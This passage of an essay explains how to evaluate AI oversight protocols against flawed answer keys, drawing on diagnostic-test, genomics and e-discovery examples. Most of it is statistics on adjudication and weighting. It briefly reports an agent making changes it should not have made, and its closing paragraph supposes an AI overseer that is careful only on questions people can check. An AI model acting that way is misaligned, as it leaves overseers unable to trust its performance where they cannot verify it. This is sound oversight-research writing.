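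*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is a good model for publishing re-judged results. Of 79 positive results that the comparison methods contradicted, further tests supported the new panel on 76 and were inconclusive on three. The paper gives these results beside its unrevised figures, so readers can see how the panel scored and how many of its "false" positives were probably real. Publishing the individual rulings also means that when someone develops a new protocol, an evaluator can re-judge only its new disputes and update the key for everyone.

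### Estimating the mistakes that everyone shares

The FDA describes a design called partial verification. Researchers apply the best available method to every case where two tests disagree and to a random sample of the cases where they agree. They then have to weight the results, because disputed cases make up a much larger share of the re-tested group than of all cases.

When researchers re-test only a fraction of a group, Alonzo and Pepe weight each result by the inverse of that fraction. In the chlamydia data, 294 specimens were negative by both culture and the new test. If a laboratory re-tested 147 of them, each result would count twice, and the standard error of the new test's sensitivity would be only 15% larger than if all 294 were re-tested. Alonzo and Pepe advise re-testing every specimen that was positive only on the new test, since there are usually few of these.

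In an oversight test with 200 disputed and 800 agreed questions, an evaluator might re-judge all the disputed questions and 200 of the agreed ones. Each sampled question then stands for four. With *x* for the number of disputed questions a protocol got right and *y* for the number of sampled agreed questions it got right,

accuracy = (*x* + 4*y*) / 1,000.

The agreed questions include 16 wrong keys, so a typical sample of 200 contains four. Suppose the adjudicator makes no mistakes.

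| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 200 disputed questions | 52 | 90 |
| Right on the 200 sampled agreed questions | 196 | 196 |
| Estimated right on all 800 agreed questions | 784 | 784 |
| **Estimated accuracy** | **83.6%** | **87.4%** |

These are the true figures. Correcting only the disputed questions gave 85.2% and 89.0%, each 1.6 points too high, and the sample removes that error. An evaluator who forgot the weights and counted right answers among the 400 re-judged questions would get 62.0% for A and 71.5% for B. Both figures are far too low, and B's lead grows to 9.5 points, because half the re-judged questions are disputed, compared with a fifth of the whole test.

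This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only four wrong keys. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of wrong keys among the 800 agreed questions runs from roughly 4 to 40, so B's accuracy could be from 85.0% to 88.6%, and A's from 81.2% to 84.8%. B's lead on these questions is 3.8 points whatever the total is, because each wrong key found among the agreed questions lowers both scores equally.

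The interval matters for decisions about B alone. If a company requires B to be right at least 87% of the time, it can't determine from this sample whether B qualifies. Re-judging 400 of the agreed questions would narrow the interval to roughly 10 to 30 wrong keys, which still leaves B's accuracy between 86% and 88%.

A small adjudicator error rate can distort the results more among the agreed questions than among the disputed ones. The sample contains 196 sound questions, so an adjudicator who wrongly overturns 2% of them adds about four sound keys wrongly counted as flawed to the four real errors. This doubles the estimate to 32 wrong keys and makes B's accuracy appear to be 85.8%. It is therefore worth having a second adjudicator independently check any agreed question that the first one overturns, which takes only a few extra rulings.

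### Human labels made without the evaluators' verdicts

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) follows much of this procedure. The study uses tau2-bench, a test in which an AI agent talks to simulated airline or shop customers and can change their bookings and orders. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. Im also had AI judges read the conversations and decide whether the agent had done well.

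Two annotators then labeled 120 of the 2,160 conversations. Im drew these from groups defined partly by which evaluators agreed with each other, and recorded how many conversations each sampled conversation represented so that the results could be weighted back to the full set. The annotators saw the company's policy, the conversation and the changes the agent had made, but not the evaluators' verdicts, the expected answer or the model's name. They labeled the conversations separately, then met to settle their disagreements and wrote down their reasons.

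The human labels show that both the answer key and the main AI judge make mistakes. The benchmark's scoring failed 9 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect, so an overseer who passed those nine would have lost points unfairly. But the judge was probably wrong in most of its disagreements with the key. The benchmark agreed with the human labels 81.8% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, while the judge agreed with them 58.4% of the time. The judge also passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators found that the agent had made a change it should not have made.

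Im kept the original labels, so readers can check how much the final discussion affected the results. Of the 360 labels, 80 came from that discussion. Leaving out those 80 changed the ranking of evaluators only on whether the agent had followed company policy. The annotators had agreed least on that question, and Im draws no conclusion about how the evaluators rank on it.

The annotators weren't fully independent. One was Im, who had designed one of the evaluators, and the other was a colleague. Hiding the evaluators' verdicts kept the annotators from copying them, but Im could still have relied on the assumptions built into Im's own evaluator.

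### Cheaper alternatives

The table compares several ways to score A and B, assuming an adjudicator who is never wrong.

| Method | Questions re-judged | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report agreement with the original key | 0 | 90.0% | 82.6% |
| Re-judge disputes and drop wrong keys | 200 | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Re-judge disputes and correct the key | 200 | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| Re-judge disputes and 200 agreed questions | 400 | 83.6% | 87.4% |
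| Re-judge everything | 1,000 | 83.6% | 87.4% |

Reporting only agreement with the key takes no extra work, and it is honest if the evaluator doesn't call the result accuracy. The FDA recommends reporting agreement when no reference standard exists or can be constructed. It also advises researchers to report agreement on positive and negative cases separately, since overall agreement can be high even when two tests rarely agree on who is ill. Similarly, if the key marked only 3% of items as flawed, an overseer who never reported a flaw would agree with it on 97% of items. But agreement can't show whether B's many disagreements with the key are a strength or a weakness.

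Dropping questions with a doubtful key can preserve the wrong ranking. If the evaluator removes the 64 questions whose keys proved wrong, 936 remain. A gets credit for 844 of them and B for 826, so A still leads by 1.9 percentage points. B was right on all 64 dropped questions and A on only 8, so dropping them removes most of B's advantage. Dropping every disputed question is worse, because both protocols match the key on all 800 that remain and score 100%.

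Dropping items does less harm if they are few or don't favor any system. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests how accurately AI models write bibliography entries. Simple matching rules settled 94.1% of the fields, and an AI judge decided the rest. Leaving out the judged fields raised every model's accuracy but didn't change the ranking. The researchers could show this only because they had scored those fields too.

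An evaluator can build a composite reference standard without ruling on the overseers' disputes, but every item needs a second opinion. Suppose a second expert answers all 1,000 questions and a third decides wherever the key and the second expert differ. If the key and both experts are each right 92% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the third expert has to answer about 147 questions. The roughly 1,147 extra answers reduce the error rate from 8% to 1.8%. If all three follow the same mistaken rule, though, the error rate could stay close to 8%.

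Latent class analysis is a statistical method that needs no adjudicator. It infers the hidden truth from the pattern of agreement among three or more tests, usually by assuming that their errors are independent. Alonzo and Pepe show that the results can be badly wrong when this assumption is false. Suppose half the patients are infected, and three tests all detect the same 80% of infections and never give a false alarm. The tests then always agree, so an analysis that assumes independent errors will estimate that 40% of patients are infected and that the tests miss nobody. Three AI overseers built on the same model could easily share errors and mislead the analysis in the same way.

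### When is a key good enough?

The Genome in a Bottle consortium publishes lists of the genetic variants in a few well-studied people, which developers use as answer keys to test software that finds variants. The consortium considers a list fit for use if, when a good method disagrees with it, the method is wrong at least half the time.

*Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* describes how the consortium checked one version of its list. The developers of 13 sets of results each examined a random sample of their own apparent errors. They found that the list was right and their method was wrong in 96% of cases in regions that an earlier version had covered, and in 91% of cases elsewhere. The developers could see the list's answers, but the result is more convincing because they had good reason to look for mistakes in the list.

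The rule can warn of a flawed key, but a key can pass it and still give the wrong ranking. The HaluEval labels in Li and colleagues' audit would have failed it badly, since only 4 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors were real. In the two-protocol example, 92 of A's 100 marked errors are real, as are 110 of B's 174 (63%). The key passes for both protocols but ranks the worse one first.

On two-option questions, the rule is met whenever the key is at least as accurate as the overseer, so it is a sensible check on whether the key can be used to find an overseer's mistakes. To rank protocols, an evaluator should also compare the share of each protocol's marked errors that are real. If that share is 92% for one protocol and only 63% for the other, the key's error marks are much less reliable for the second.

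In *Small variant benchmark from a complete assembly of X and Y chromosomes*, Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2025) made the rule stricter. They divided the disagreements into 15 groups, such as those in hard-to-map regions, and sampled from each. They required 95% confidence that the key was right in more than half of each method's disagreements. The key met this requirement for every method, and the lowest confidence limit was 55%.

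An answer key can have good overall figures and still be unreliable in one area. For sequencing technology made by the company Element, most of the apparent errors involving small insertions and deletions were mistakes in the draft list. These mistakes were in long runs of a single repeated DNA letter, where other studies have found Element's technology highly accurate. Wagner and colleagues then excluded some of these regions, along with every variant that reviewers had judged wrong or unsure. This made the list more reliable, but it may also have removed places where Element's method would have shown an advantage, just as dropping wrong keys removes B's advantage.

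### Who adjudicates when overseers beat the experts?

This procedure depends on an adjudicator who can tell who is right. If the people using an AI protocol are more accurate than every available expert, an expert adjudicator may reject their best answers, and the results would then reproduce the experts' mistakes despite the blinding and weighting.

Adjudicators may not need to be better than the overseers in general, because they can spend an hour on a question that the key's author answered in five minutes, and can use references and software. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) found that even one expert's judgments leave room for improvement. Roger Christman, a state archivist in Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, Christman re-judged a sample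 of 2,798 without seeing the earlier decisions, then judged the 901 disagreements a third time, also blind. The first two reviews agreed on only about 60% of the emails that at least one of them had classed as archival records.

Cormack and Grossman used the third judgment to settle these cases and weighted the sample in the way Alonzo and Pepe describe. By that standard, a combination of software and human review was slightly more precise than Christman's original review, with no significant difference in how many relevant emails it found. The combined method would have required reading less than half as many emails. Both methods relied on some of the judgments used to set the standard, so both probably look better than they would against an independent one.

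A second look can catch slips and hasty decisions, but not a mistaken belief that the expert still holds. It's also unclear how much blinding helps. Cormack and Grossman point out that knowing the earlier answers may bias an adjudicator but may also help them deliberate better. More research doesn't always help either, as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment showed.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. If two protocols give different answers about whether a software update will cause a failure, the evaluator can install it and see. The FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard for the same reason. But outcomes can take years and depend partly on luck, and evaluators see them only for options that someone tried. If a company installs only the updates that its overseer approves, nobody finds out whether the rejected ones were safe.

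Since A and B differ on only 126 questions, an evaluator could save money by obtaining outcomes for a random 40 of them. B would come out ahead in well over 95% of such samples. Obtaining outcomes is practical for software updates, but not for the research proposals in *TASTE*, where each pair would take sixteen person-months.

Formal proof and execution are faster. A proof checker can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, and a computer can run a program to see whether it gives the right output. But both methods depend on a correct specification. A valid proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one intended, and a test may check for something that a correct program doesn't need, as with the nine correct conversations that failed tau2-bench's database check. Execution also can't settle whether an essay is misleading or a policy is fair.

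Researchers who plant a bug in a program know where it is, even if the program is too long for any expert to find it. The same idea works for constructed cases. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* generates its applications backward from the rules, so the right decision follows from how each case was built. Even so, two annotators who worked without the key agreed on the decision in only 80% of the 20 cases they both judged, and they agreed on exactly which clauses decided it in only 15%. Either the cases were hard for people or some of them were less clear than the researchers intended.

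Planted errors are also limited to the kinds of mistakes people think to insert. As with *FindTheFlaws*, a real bug that isn't in the key counts as a false alarm until someone checks it.

Another AI model could re-judge the disputes, but it may agree with an overseer only because both make the same mistakes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with planted defects, had a second model re-check 40 earlier verdicts on reported defects. It agreed with all 40. The paper warns against treating this as verification because the models' errors may be related and only one of the 40 verdicts had rejected a defect as not real. A model that accepted every report would have agreed on 32 of the 40.

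Experts who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to estimate how accurate an AI system is. Suppose each question has four options, and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. An overseer who is wrong will then have picked the ruled-out option a third of the time, so

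accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of questions on which the overseer picks the ruled-out option).

If that share is 4%, the overseer is right 88% of the time, even though nobody has identified any of the right answers. But experts will usually find it easiest to rule out implausible options, which a good overseer seldom picks. Most of the overseer's mistakes would then go unnoticed, and the accuracy estimate would be too high.

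These methods have different weaknesses, so an evaluator can learn more by using several. If B beats A on proofs, planted errors and later outcomes, it is probably also better on similar questions that nobody can settle. This extrapolation is weakest for questions of judgment, such as which research project matters more. It could also fail if an AI overseer has learned to be careful only on the kinds of questions that people can check.
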